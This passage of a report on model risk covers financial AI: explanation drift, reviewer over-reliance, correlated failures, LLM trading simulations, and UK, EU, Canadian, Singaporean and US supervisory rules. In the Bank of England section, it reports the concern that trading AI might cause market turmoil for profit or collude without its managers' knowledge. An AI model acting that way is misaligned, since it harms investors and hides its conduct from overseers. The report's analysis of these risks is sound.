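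This works only if the explanation reflects what the model does. The Bank of England's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025) warned that SHAP, LIME and partial dependence plots assume that inputs are unrelated, which they seldom are. In one comparison by Bank staff, an input that should have ranked 36th in importance ranked second.

When income and rent rise and fall together among a lender's applicants, two models can give nearly the same scores but have different explanations. One model might take 40 points of its score from income and none from rent, while another takes 20 from each, and both take 30 from missed payments. An explanation would rank income first for the first model and missed payments first for the second. Some explanation methods also change one input at a time to see how the score responds, which creates applicants with high incomes and tiny rents, a combination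 that is rare in the model's training data.

The Bank concluded that these methods are likely to mislead people about how a model behaves. Its evidence for this is less clear, because the Bank seems to have compared the rankings with each input's true importance in the data. If a model relies on rent as a substitute for income, an explanation that puts rent first describes the model correctly. A validator who reads the ranking as a list of what causes default could still be badly wrong.

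Explanations can also become outdated. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, tested this on the same 590,540 card payments as Dasari, using a model that flags unusual payments without learning from labels. To check an explanation, Ozechi set its five highest-ranked inputs to typical values and measured how much the model's score changed. A large change means those inputs did drive the score.

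When Ozechi applied explanations from an old model to an updated one, the change was only 72% to 77% as large as with fresh explanations. The gap did not widen over four successive periods, and the old explanations still did about 14 to 16 times better than randomly chosen inputs. The ranking of the inputs stayed similar between periods, so a validator who checked only its stability could miss the loss. A bank should therefore produce new explanations after updating a model.

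Ozechi also found that explanations of a model's scores became up to 11% less accurate between the first and last periods, and attributed this to drift. But even the model trained on the last period showed a decline, so part of the decline must come from the later payments themselves, not from the model's age. The experiment covered only one dataset, one kind of model and one method of explanation.

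### Over-reliance and Green's objection

A better model can make its reviewers less careful. If each check takes a minute, a reviewer finds an error every ten minutes on average when the model is wrong in one case in ten, but only every hundred minutes when it is wrong in one case in a hundred, which gives the reviewer less reason to stay alert. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* set out this argument in a formal model and tested it on 181 professional recruiters, who each assessed 44 job applications. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and made less accurate assessments than those with the worse one.

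*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in college admissions. Equally good models can give different predictions for the same applicant, and this arbitrary variation hardly affected the experts' decisions. That is reassuring about over-reliance, but the result would have been the same if the experts had ignored the predictions altogether, in which case the predictions would not have helped them.

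Ben Green, who studies technology policy at the University of Michigan, used evidence of this kind to challenge human oversight as a safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that they depend on abilities people mostly lack. People are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so they accept bad recommendations and overrule good ones. He also argued that such oversight does harm by making a faulty algorithm look safe and shifting the blame from those who built and bought it to the employee who approved its output.

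Green wrote about governments, but financial firms also face legal duties of human oversight, and the fraud tests support part of his case. The analysts became more confident without deciding better, and they could not have noticed the frauds that raised no alert. The lending experiments suggest that people can sometimes improve on a model, but that adding a person to the process does not guarantee an improvement.

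The usual reply to Green is that a firm can give reviewers the authority, time and training they need. The evidence is strongest for authority. Credit2B's lenders improved their results once they could easily change the recommended limit. JPMorgan's model reviewers found real defects in 2012 but could not stop the model. Lu recommends that lenders set rules for when staff may overrule a model and regularly check how those decisions turn out.

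At the 51 seconds per payment in the follow-up test, reviewing the 5,620 alerts in the example would take about 80 hours, or a day's work for 11 people. At ten minutes each, it would take about 940 hours, or a day's work for 125 people. A bank could give that much time to only a small share of its alerts, so it would have to choose them well.

Training fraud reviewers depends on feedback, but they often learn late or never whether a payment was fraudulent. A bank can give them quicker feedback by adding past payments with known outcomes to their queue. If reviewers catch 60 of 200 frauds added this way, their recall is 30%, give or take about 6 points, and the bank can tell them the same day which ones they missed.

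Such a test would also meet Green's demand that an agency show evidence that its form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm. Testing reviewers on old frauds would measure only how well they recognise what the bank already knows, so the bank would have to invent new scams to find out how reviewers would handle them.

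## 2025 and 2026: whether many firms' models could fail together

A bank can test its own models and reviewers, but it can't learn from those tests whether other banks would make the same mistake at the same time. If one lender underestimates risk and has to stop lending, its competitors can serve its customers, but if most lenders make that error together, borrowers may be unable to find another lender.

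Models at different firms could fail together in three ways:

- Shared data and methods: lenders build separate models from the same records or the same free software, and all of them inherit an error in it.
- Shared suppliers: firms rent a score, a language model or computing power from one company, and its faulty update or outage reaches all of them.
- Similar reactions: trading systems with no error in them respond to one signal by selling the same assets at once, much as the quant funds did in August 2007.

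### Ten lenders and one score

Suppose each of ten lenders has a 10% chance in any year of badly underestimating its borrowers' defaults. The table compares lenders whose errors are independent with lenders that all use one vendor's score. In the middle column, the lenders have their own models but share some data. An error in that data makes all ten models fail in 5% of years. In other years, each model has an independent 5.3% chance of failing, which keeps each lender's total risk at 10%.

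| Lenders that fail in a year | Independent models | Own models, some shared data | One vendor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9% | 55.3% | 90% |
| One or two | 58.1% | 38.4% | 0% |
| Three to nine | 7.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| All ten | One in ten billion | 5.0% | 10% |
| Average number | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A supervisor who examined each lender separately would find the same 10% risk in all three columns. The past record could even mislead the supervisor, because five years without a failure at any lender would occur 59% of the time with the shared score but only 0.5% of the time with independent models.

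The vendor's score may still be better, because the vendor can learn from more loans than any single lender. If its annual chance of failure were 2% instead of 10%, failures would fall from an average of one a year to one every five years, but all ten lenders would fail together about once in 50 years. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much more damage ten simultaneous failures do than ten separate ones. A lender choosing a score has little reason to consider the extra damage, since most of it falls on others.

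Applicants face a similar problem when lenders share a model. If ten lenders use independent models and each refuses 20% of creditworthy applicants, the chance that all ten refuse a given creditworthy applicant is about one in ten million. If all ten use the same score and cutoff, the chance is 20%.

### The Bank of England's analysis

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) looks for risks to the whole British financial system. In April 2025, the FPC warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that an unknown error in widely used open-source components could lead many firms to misprice credit together. It compared this with the years before 2008, when lenders and investors collectively mispriced mortgage risk.

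Its example of a shared supplier failing was the flawed update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted computers worldwide in July 2024, including those running some banking and payment services. Firms notice an outage immediately and can switch to a fallback model if it doesn't depend on the same supplier. But they may not notice a faulty score until the labels arrive months later. An ECB paper from November 2026, described in EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), adds that firms can share a risk even when they use the same technology for different tasks. If one bank uses a language model to investigate fraud and another uses the same model to read loan applications, an outage would stop both tasks.

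In markets, the FPC was mainly concerned that AI systems might build up similar positions and then sell together under stress. It also thought AI could improve risk management and give individual investors more varied portfolios. A less familiar danger was that trading models might learn that turmoil is profitable and act to cause it, or collude without their managers' knowledge. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes related research on how well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to exploit investors who buy because prices are rising. This differs from herding because the speculators profit from other traders' imitation without imitating anyone themselves.

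The trading firms and hedge funds that the Bank of England consulted mostly developed their models in-house and kept people involved in decisions. In-house development protects them from a vendor's mistake, but separately built models can still lead to similar portfolios, as happened in August 2007.

A year later, the FPC reviewed the evidence again. It found little sign that firms used advanced AI for core lending, insurance or trading decisions, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), published that April. This was partly because firms thought the technology's unpredictability outweighed the gains. The FPC expected the risk to grow, perhaps quickly, as the technology improved. It also noted that firms deciding whether to deploy AI agents may ignore harm to others, such as more payment fraud or sharper market movements.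 It asked the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority to study agents in payments and financial markets.

### Parliament asks for a stress test

After an inquiry into AI in financial services, the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the regulators to run AI-specific stress tests and accused the Bank of a "wait and see" approach. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability (not the Joseph Breeden of the mortgage study), rejected that description. Her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026) described two pieces of work.

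The first is a set of scenarios for how AI investment and adoption could affect the economy and markets. The Bank will use them in its wider stress testing. The second is a simulation, with foreign partners, of the conditions in which AI trading agents might herd and worsen a crisis. The Bank could also use it to explore whether developers can reduce herding by building public-policy aims into the agents' objectives.

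Bruce (2026) reports in *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* that the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, gave the Bank some credit but criticised the Treasury. Rules in place since November 2024 let regulators oversee technology suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, but only after the Treasury designates them. By April 2026 it had designated none, though a minister expected the first decisions that year.

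In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched a simulation project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) compares portfolio managers that run on large language models with others that follow fixed rules. The plan includes testing how the agents behave under stress and ways to change that behaviour. In October the Bank of England was also considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). No results from Project Logos appear to have been released by early December 2026, and the published evidence on herding so far comes from other researchers.

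### When copying other traders pays

Herding means setting aside one's own information to follow other people, and it can be rational. Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth $0 or $100, and each trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time. The first two traders buy. The third has a signal that the asset is worthless, but she infers that the first two had good signals. Bayes' theorem gives

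odds that the asset is worth $100 = (0.7/0.3)² × (0.3/0.7) = 7/3

That is a probability of 70%, so the asset is worth $70 to her on average. If the price is still $50, she should buy despite her own signal. Later traders will reason the same way, so the first two purchases determine what they all do, and their own signals never influence the market. Economists call this an information cascade.

However, if the price has already adjusted to the two purchases, it is about $84, and the third trader should sell. Copying earlier traders is therefore profitable only when the price does not yet fully reflect the information in their trades.

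Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated a classic experiment of this kind at the Federal Reserve, using language models in place of the original finance professionals. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) summarises the results. The models followed their private signals in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Cascades accounted for 0% to 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'.

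The models herded more when Hansen and Lee explicitly told them to maximise profit, as a firm would probably tell its trading agent to do. They began to copy others when doing so was profitable, though they still missed most of those opportunities and also made more copying trades that lost money. Hansen and Lee also found that the models had inherited some human biases.

The experiment gave each trader separate information, which real AI traders may not have. Suppose 100 of them read a headline, and each has a 30% chance of wrongly taking it as a reason to sell. If their readings are independent, about 30 sell. If all 100 use one model that reads the headline the same way, there is a 30% chance that all of them sell. No trader has copied another in either case, so a test for herding would find nothing. Hansen and Lee's results are good evidence that language models imitate less than people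 do in this setting, but we can learn little from them about the danger from a shared model.

### Bubbles in simulated markets

In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), language models traded with each other over many rounds, and prices mostly stayed close to the asset's fundamental value, the value justified by its future payments. Human traders in similar experiments often produce a boom and then a crash. But the models' final portfolios were closer in value to each other than people's were, which the paper interprets as less variety in strategy. A market can therefore be calmer in ordinary conditions even when its traders are more alike.

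*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports more human-like behaviour. Its AI traders tended to sell winning investments and hold losing ones, and they expected recent price movements to continue. They also acted on their expectations more consistently than people do, which could strengthen a bubble. Changing their instructions changed these habits. In *Machine Spirits* (2026), the behaviour of markets with language models varied so much that it was hard to predict whether a bubble would form.

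The disagreement suggests that the choice of model, instructions and market rules matters more than whether the traders are AI. If so, similar instructions at different firms could also make their models fail together. In June 2026, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England warned that agents "could amplify volatility in stress" if they all responded the same way to similar prompts (The Business Times, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*, 2026).

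None of these simulations reproduces a real market. *Dissecting AI Trading* leaves open whether its results would hold where people and AI trade together. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), which studies coordination failures, cautions that its results do not forecast real crises.

### Danielsson and Uthemann on faster crises

Jon Danielsson, whose work on endogenous risk came up earlier, and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada argue in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024) that AI could make future crises faster and more intense, even if it acts rationally and doesn't imitate anyone. In a crisis, each bank must decide whether to hold its assets or sell them and keep the cash, and the best choice depends on what the other banks do.

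Suppose a bank gains $2 million by holding an asset if the others hold too, but loses $10 million by holding if they sell. Selling immediately costs it $1 million either way. If p is the probability that the others sell, holding is better when

2 × (1 − p) − 10 × p > −1

which means when p is below 25%. Ten banks whose estimates range from 10% to 40% will not all do the same thing. Ten banks with the same model will all hold at 24% and all sell at 26%, so a tiny piece of bad news can tip the whole market.

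AI can also reach that decision much faster than a committee of managers. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore expect it to calm markets when a shock looks manageable, but to make a serious crisis unfold in minutes or hours instead of days or weeks. Authorities had weeks to arrange the rescue of the hedge fund LTCM in 1998, and they would have much less time to respond to such a crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann want authorities to build their own AI systems, connect them to those of private firms and set up emergency lending that starts automatically.

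Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr warned in November 2026 that AI agents could speed up bank runs, and that traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data might respond to news in similar ways, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

This argument is mostly theoretical, however, and speed can help as well as harm. Fast buyers might shorten an episode of forced selling like that of August 2007, but a bank could still run out of cash before anyone can help it.

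### How much autonomy AI traders have

AI can speed up a crisis in this way only if it also has the authority to trade. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives figures from the October 2026 survey in which the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority asked firms how they used AI agents.

| Use of AI agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Supporting decisions that people control | 80% |
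| Acting within defined limits | 46% |
| Acting with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Acting with broad autonomy | 2% |

These figures cover every kind of task, so an agent that answers customers' questions counts as much as one that trades. In November the FPC still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited. Traders interviewed for *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) expected people to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships. Traders have an obvious interest in that forecast, but it agrees with the Bank's evidence.

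But the number of firms is a poor guide to the danger, because a few large funds can move a market. Autonomy may also spread quickly. Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, said in autumn 2026 that most uses still involved limited autonomy but that agents were starting to take on more discretion in areas such as trading strategies (The Brussels Times, *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*, 2026).

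### What would settle the disagreement

The evidence that AI traders herd less than people comes mostly from calm, simple settings, while Danielsson and Uthemann's argument is about crises. Settling the question would require observing whether AI traders' decisions become more alike under stress, and whether they then sell together sooner than people in the same position. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* notes that no experiment has yet tested whether herding rises under stress.

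Even a moderate increase in the correlation between AI traders' decisions would matter. Suppose each of 100 AI traders has a 50% chance of selling on a given day. If their decisions are independent, the number of sellers has a standard deviation of 5, so it will nearly always be between 40 and 60. If the correlation between any two traders' decisions rises to 0.3, the standard deviation rises to about 28, and days when almost all of them sell become fairly common. The average number of sellers is 50 in both cases, so tracking the average would not reveal the change.

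Researchers could test this in a simulation by giving people and AI agents the same holdings, debts and news, then adding losses and margin calls. They would need both copies of one model and agents built on different models, to separate the effect of stress from that of a shared supplier. Danielsson and Uthemann's case would be much weaker if the AI agents' sales remained more varied than people's. If the agents instead sold together and faster, Hansen and Lee's results from calm markets would offer little reassurance.

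A real crisis would provide better evidence, but only if supervisors could tell which orders came from AI agents and which model each agent used. They could then compare AI-managed and human-managed portfolios that had similar holdings and debts before the crisis. Without that comparison, they could not rule out that AI agents sold because the news was bad enough for anyone to sell.

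## 2023 to 2026: what the UK, the EU, Canada and Singapore expect

Supervisors still do most of their work one firm at a time. The main standard on models for British banks is *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), usually called SS1/23. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, issued it. SS1/23 took effect on 17 May 2024 and covers all of a bank's models, whether or not they use AI.

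It applies only to banks, building societies and certain investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital with their own models. The PRA first proposed to include every bank, then narrowed the scope while it worked out a lighter regime for small ones, according to *PS6/23* (2023), its reply to comments on the draft. Insurers and most payment companies are outside its scope, although many of them also rely on fraud models.

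The document has five principles:

- Identification: the bank keeps an inventory of its models and puts each one in a tier, according to how much depends on it and how complex it is.
- Governance: the board decides how much model risk the bank will accept, and a named senior manager, most likely the chief risk officer, answers for the whole system.
- Development and use: developers test a model on data from varied past conditions and on plausible future ones.
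- Validation: validators report to different managers from the developers and can take their concerns to the board.
- Mitigants: the bank has procedures for adjusting, restricting or replacing a model that performs badly.

Whoever approves a model must also ensure that the developers make the fixes the validators recommend. JPMorgan approved its new VaR model in 2012 with a list of such fixes, and nobody completed them.

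The PRA's definition of a model is wider than the 2011 American one because it includes methods with qualitative output. The PRA wanted to cover systems that recommend products to customers, for example. The definition also seems to cover a language model that writes up a fraud case. The PRA also expects banks to consider applying parts of SS1/23 to complicated rule-based systems, such as those that detect money laundering.

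### The range a model was built for

A bank's inventory should record each model's operating boundaries, meaning the range of data developers used to estimate it, including how the inputs moved together. For example, a loss model might be built on years in which unemployment ran from 3% to 10% and household incomes changed by between −3% and 6% a year, with incomes always weak when unemployment was high. A month with 9% unemployment and 5% income growth is inside both ranges, but that combination never appeared in the data. American lenders faced a similar combination in 2020, when unemployment also went far outside its old range.

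The PRA wants banks to assume that model risk is higher beyond these boundaries. Directors should know where the boundaries are for the most important models and what the bank will do if those models perform worse.

However, operating boundaries describe only the inputs. The 250 scam payments in the earlier example looked ordinary, so they were well inside the fraud model's boundaries even though it missed 90% of them. To detect this kind of concept drift, a bank has to use labels to compare the model's performance with thresholds set during development, which is the other part of the PRA's approach.

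### Models that recalibrate themselves

Some models adjust their own parameters as new data arrives. The PRA worries that many small changes, which no one would test individually, can add up to a large one.

Suppose a credit model recalibrates every month, and the bank treats a change of more than 5% in the average predicted default rate as material and tests it. If each recalibration raises the average by 2%, a bank that compares each version with the previous month's will never run the test, even though the average rises 27% in a year. If it instead compares each version with the last one its validators examined, it will run the test in the third month.

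The draft of SS1/23 had a separate clause on self-adjusting models. Some firms objected that rerunning performance tests automatically would take too much computing power, particularly for trading algorithms. In the final version the PRA folded the clause into its general expectation on model changes, so a bank must test a self-adjusting model once the accumulated change is material.

The test compares the predictions of the old and new versions with actual outcomes, which is difficult for credit models. A model that predicts default within a year will have recalibrated itself twelve more times before the outcomes are complete, so the bank may learn that a version it stopped using eleven months ago was better. The banks in the ECB's workshops avoided this problem by keeping their models fixed between retrainings.

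### Overlays need a reason and an end

SS1/23 calls overlays "post-model adjustments". When managers see an estimate that includes one, they should also see the estimate without it. In the earlier example of pandemic lending, they would see the model's expected loss of $30 million next to the adjusted $18 million. The bank should write down why it made the adjustment, how to calculate it and when to reduce or remove it. Someone independent should check that it still fits the loans, and the bank should evaluate how well its adjustments have performed.

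If the bank keeps making the same adjustment for the same weakness, it should consider whether the model itself needs rebuilding. Some firms feared that heavy paperwork would discourage useful overlays, and the PRA responded by making the requirements more proportionate to the size of the adjustment. The firms had reason to worry, because a long approval process in 2020 would have left banks reporting losses that their own staff did not believe. But under these rules, a removal date or a comparison with actual losses would have quickly exposed the -40% overlay that outlived its purpose in the earlier example.

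Banks can keep using a model that persistently misses its performance thresholds, but only with extra controls, such as more frequent checks or a comparison with an alternative model. They should decide beforehand how large a miss they will tolerate.

Because these are expectations, banks have some choice about how to meet them. The PRA's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) add that meeting them is not a condition for permission to use an internal capital model. The same amendments tell banks with that permission to assess their stress-test models against SS1/23.

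### What the PRA told 21 firms

The PRA (2025) discussed AI under SS1/23 with 21 firms at two sessions for chief risk officers, on 20 and 22 October 2025. The Bank of England's slides from the sessions describe several ways practice fell short of policy.

The first concerned tiers. A firm's policy might put every AI model at medium complexity or higher, while its inventory listed the same models as low complexity. The PRA did not report how many firms had done this. The mismatch matters because the tier determines how thoroughly validators examine a model and how often anyone checks it afterwards. The PRA also warned that a technique may look unimportant in any single portfolio but matter a great deal if the firm uses it in all of them.

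The second was that checks were too rare. Most firms said that they checked riskier models more often, but their policies generally did not set a frequency. The PRA thinks six months between checks may be too long for a model that can recalibrate itself.

Six months between checks can also be too long for a model that never changes. Suppose complete labels take 120 days, the bank checks its fraud model at the end of June and December, and a new scam starts on 3 March. On 30 June the bank has complete labels only up to 2 March, so the check finds nothing. The bank learns about the scam on 31 December, nearly ten months after it began. With monthly checks, it would have seen the first evidence on 31 July, after nearly five months. Daily checks would save only a few more weeks, because most of the remaining delay comes from waiting for labels.

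The PRA had three suggestions for models that deteriorate quickly:

- Clear numerical triggers that send a model back to the validators, linked to the amount of model risk the board has accepted.
- Fallback models, or challenger models that run alongside the main one for comparison.
- In extreme cases, "kill switches" that turn the model off.

A kill switch is of little use for fraud detection without a fallback. In the example of the new scam, the failing model still caught 625 of 1,000 frauds. If the bank had switched it off and approved everything, all 1,000 would have gone through instead of 375. The fallback also has to be able to catch fraud that the main model misses. An older model trained on the same kinds of fraud would miss the new scam too, but a simple rule that delays large first payments to new payees might catch some of it. A kill switch makes more sense for an AI agent whose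 actions cause harm, such as one that wrongly closes customers' accounts, because people can take over its work, although they will be slower.

On the slides, the PRA went too far when it described deteriorating performance as a consequence of poor testing during development. Better testing would catch some failures, and the PRA is right that splitting data into training and test sets cannot reveal a problem if both come from the same unrepresentative sample. But no test in 2019 could have included the pandemic's benefit payments, and developers can't test a fraud model on a scam that nobody has invented yet. A bank that took the statement literally might spend money on development that it needs for monitoring.

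### What firms told the Bank of England

Late in 2025 the Bank of England also held three meetings about obstacles to using AI, one with smaller and UK-focused banks, one with the largest international banks, and one with insurers. Its summary reports broad support for the Bank's approach. Several participants called SS1/23 pragmatic, and most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI.

The firms were less comfortable with how they validated models. Validators traditionally try to understand how a model turns its inputs into outputs. Several firms said this was no longer tenable, or not fully effective, for complex AI. They also thought AI agents made it harder to keep a human in the loop. They wanted to rely more on testing, monitoring and limits on what a whole system can do.

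The Bank's own finding that common explanation methods can mislead supports the firms' description of the problem, but the PRA and the firms disagree about the remedy. At the October sessions, the PRA suggested that a simpler model may sometimes be better, especially if the complex one is only slightly more accurate. The firms would rather keep the complex model and change the validation.

A weakness of their proposal is that a bank that judges a system by its results has to wait for them, while a validator who understands why a model approves a payment can sometimes foresee a failure before there are any labels. For instance, a validator might notice that a fraud model treats a familiar device as nearly conclusive evidence that a payment is safe, and ask what happens when criminals persuade customers to make the payments themselves. Limits on actions don't have this weakness. If an agent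 can refund at most £5,000 a day without approval, the bank knows it can't lose more than that a day through unapproved refunds, even if nobody understands the agent's reasoning.

Keeping a human in the loop has also lost some official support. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, consider overall accountability more important. Accountability answers part of Green's objection, since a senior manager who is accountable for a system can't easily blame the employee who approved its output. But it doesn't help anyone notice an error, so the manager still needs reviewers, tests or limits that work.

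The firms also said that changing supplier may get harder as AI models become part of agents that run through a firm's main processes. A bank could then have an approved fallback that it can't switch to in a day.

Breeden and Woods (2026), the Bank's deputy governors for financial stability and for prudential regulation, promised to build on SS1/23 that year with examples of good practice from firms, in an April 2026 letter to ministers. They also said they would keep under review whether rules that treat all technologies alike were still enough. Some firms at the meetings had asked for examples of good and bad practice, which the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) provided in October. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) followed in November and covers financial firms, as well as technology providers and social media platforms that want to offer AI agents for financial services.

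### The EU: strict on credit scores, not on fraud models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems by the harm they could do to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Annex III lists systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, but not of companies, as high-risk. Lawmakers included them because a credit score can determine whether someone gets a loan, a home or a telephone contract, and because a model trained on past lending can repeat past discrimination.

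The same entry exempts systems that detect financial fraud. These systems can also harm honest customers by blocking a payment or freezing an account, but lawmakers evidently gave more weight to their protective purpose, and other EU law requires payment firms to monitor transactions for fraud. The exemption is not based on how reliable fraud models are. The Act's monitoring and oversight duties cover credit-scoring models but not fraud models, which usually go out of date faster because fraudsters deliberately change their methods. Data protection and financial rules still apply to both.

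Article 14 deals with human oversight. Developers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires the lender using the system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to review every loan application.

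The requirement of authority has the best experimental support, from the Credit2B study. Awareness of automation bias is a weaker safeguard, because knowing about a bias does not necessarily remove it. Article 14 also sets no measure of successful oversight. A lender could train its staff, give them a stop button and formally comply without finding out how many of the model's errors they catch. To find out, it would have to test them on old cases, as described earlier.

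Two other provisions are relevant when conditions change. Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning to limit feedback loops, in which a model's biased outputs become its later training data. A lender that retrains only on the applicants it accepted risks creating such a loop. Article 26 requires users to suspend a system if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. This duty wouldn't apply if a credit model underestimated every borrower's risk by half but endangered only the lender.

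None of these duties applies to credit scoring yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that year moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028. A scoring model already in use when the rules start will fall under them only after its design changes significantly. Lenders therefore have some reason to postpone rebuilding outdated models, although ordinary retraining on new data may not count as such a change.

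### Machine learning in European capital models

The lawmakers also stated in the Act's recitals that models for calculating banks' capital should not count as high-risk. Banking law already covers these models, and the ECB approves them at the largest banks. Both sets of rules may still apply to the same model, because a bank with permission to use its own default estimates for capital must also use them in lending decisions. If such an estimate comes from an AI system and helps decide on loans to individuals, the lending use is probably high-risk even though the capital use is not.

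The ECB added a section on machine learning to its *Guide to internal models* in July 2025. Its two main conditions for accepting the technique are that the bank can explain the model adequately and that the model's performance justifies its complexity. A neural network that ranks borrowers only marginally better than a logistic regression would have difficulty meeting the second condition. The EU's capital rules also require people to review a statistical model's ratings to find and limit errors caused by the model's weaknesses.

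Those rules require the bank to add a margin of conservatism to its estimates, a step that SS1/23 leaves largely to the bank's judgement. The margin must grow when the data or methods are less satisfactory. If a bank estimates a default rate of 2% but doubts that its pandemic-era records represent future borrowers, it might have to use 2.3%. The bank then holds more capital while it is uncertain, without first having to prove the model wrong. The margin can still be too small, since the bank estimates it partly from the same historical data.

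Banks need permission before they make a material change to an approved capital model. This discourages them from tuning the model to lower their capital requirement, as JPMorgan's traders had reason to do, but it also delays fixes. A model that often changed itself materially could hardly be used under this rule.

### Canada and Singapore

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, which supervises federally regulated banks and insurers, published the final Guideline E-23 in September 2025. It takes effect on 1 May 2027. Like SS1/23, the guideline covers all types of model, and its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning. It also applies to insurers and to institutions without permission to use internal capital models, which SS1/23 does not. Firms must rate each model's risk and manage that risk from proposal to retirement, validating and monitoring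 riskier models more rigorously. When monitoring shows that a model has deteriorated, the firm should escalate the problem and decide whether to adjust, rebuild or withdraw the model.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial supervisor, wrote guidelines specifically for AI. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that MAS issued them on 7 October 2026 and that they take effect a year later, with firms allowed to phase them in. All financial institutions must make clear who is accountable for AI and manage its risks throughout its life, in proportion to those risks. Firms also answer for AI in their services even if another company built or runs it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). MAS began developing safeguards for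 AI agents with the industry in July (Lim, 2026, *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents*). It plans to ask firms in 2027 what further guidance they need (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*).

The British and Canadian approach has an advantage when conditions change because it covers all models. In 2020 traditional loss models broke down for the same reason as machine-learned ones, and a supervisor who looked only at AI would have missed the traditional models' failures. Guidelines written for AI are more useful for systems that act, such as an agent that approves refunds, because rules designed for numerical estimates are less help in deciding what such a system should be allowed to do.

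### When a model meets conditions it was not built for

The table compares what each text asks of a firm in that situation.

| | What the firm must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK, SS1/23 | Assume higher risk outside the operating boundaries; adjust, restrict, recalibrate or replace the model when it misses its thresholds | In force since May 2024 |
| EU, AI Act (credit scores for individuals) | Have trained people who can notice the problem, override the output and stop the system; suspend use if people's rights are at risk | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
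| EU, capital models | Add a larger margin of conservatism; get permission for material changes | In force |
| Canada, E-23 | Detect the deterioration, escalate it, then adjust, rebuild or withdraw the model | Applies from 1 May 2027 |
| Singapore, AI guidelines | Manage the risk throughout the system's life, in proportion to its importance | Applies from 7 October 2027, in phases |

SS1/23 sets out the most detailed expectations and is already in use. The EU's margin of conservatism is the only measure in the table that automatically protects a bank before the bank has found an error, though it covers only capital. The other measures all depend on someone noticing that conditions have changed, which is difficult when labels arrive late.

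None of the texts sets a number at which a firm must stop using a fraud or credit model. The Basle Committee set numbers for VaR in 1996, with a capital requirement that could rise from the fifth exception in 250 days, but every 99% VaR model should produce the same share of exceptions. A recall of 80%, by contrast, might be excellent for one kind of fraud and poor for another. Firms therefore have to choose their own thresholds, and a manager whose model is about to miss one has a reason to loosen it. JPMorgan's managers raised their own VaR limits in January 2012 when the old model showed that they had exceeded them. A bank that let its model owners revise thresholds in this way would get little warning of a failing model. SS1/23 offers some protection, because the board sets the bank's tolerance for model error.

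## 2026: the United States replaces its guidance and treats AI agents separately

American supervisors leave even more of these choices to the bank. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk with a shorter text, SR 26-2. It covers fewer models, focuses on larger banks, and excludes generative AI and AI agents. In November the OCC gave its bank examiners a separate framework that mainly covers these systems.

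### What changed from 2011

Banks should still examine a model's design, monitor it in use and compare its estimates with what happened. The people who challenge a model should still have the expertise, independence and influence to get it changed. However, the new guidance has a narrower scope and a looser schedule.

| | 2011 guidance (SR 11-7) | SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a model | A quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to produce estimates | A "complex" quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates |
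| Simple arithmetic and fixed rules | No explicit exclusion | Outside the definition, unless such a theory underlies the rules |
| Generative AI and AI agents | No mention | Outside the scope |
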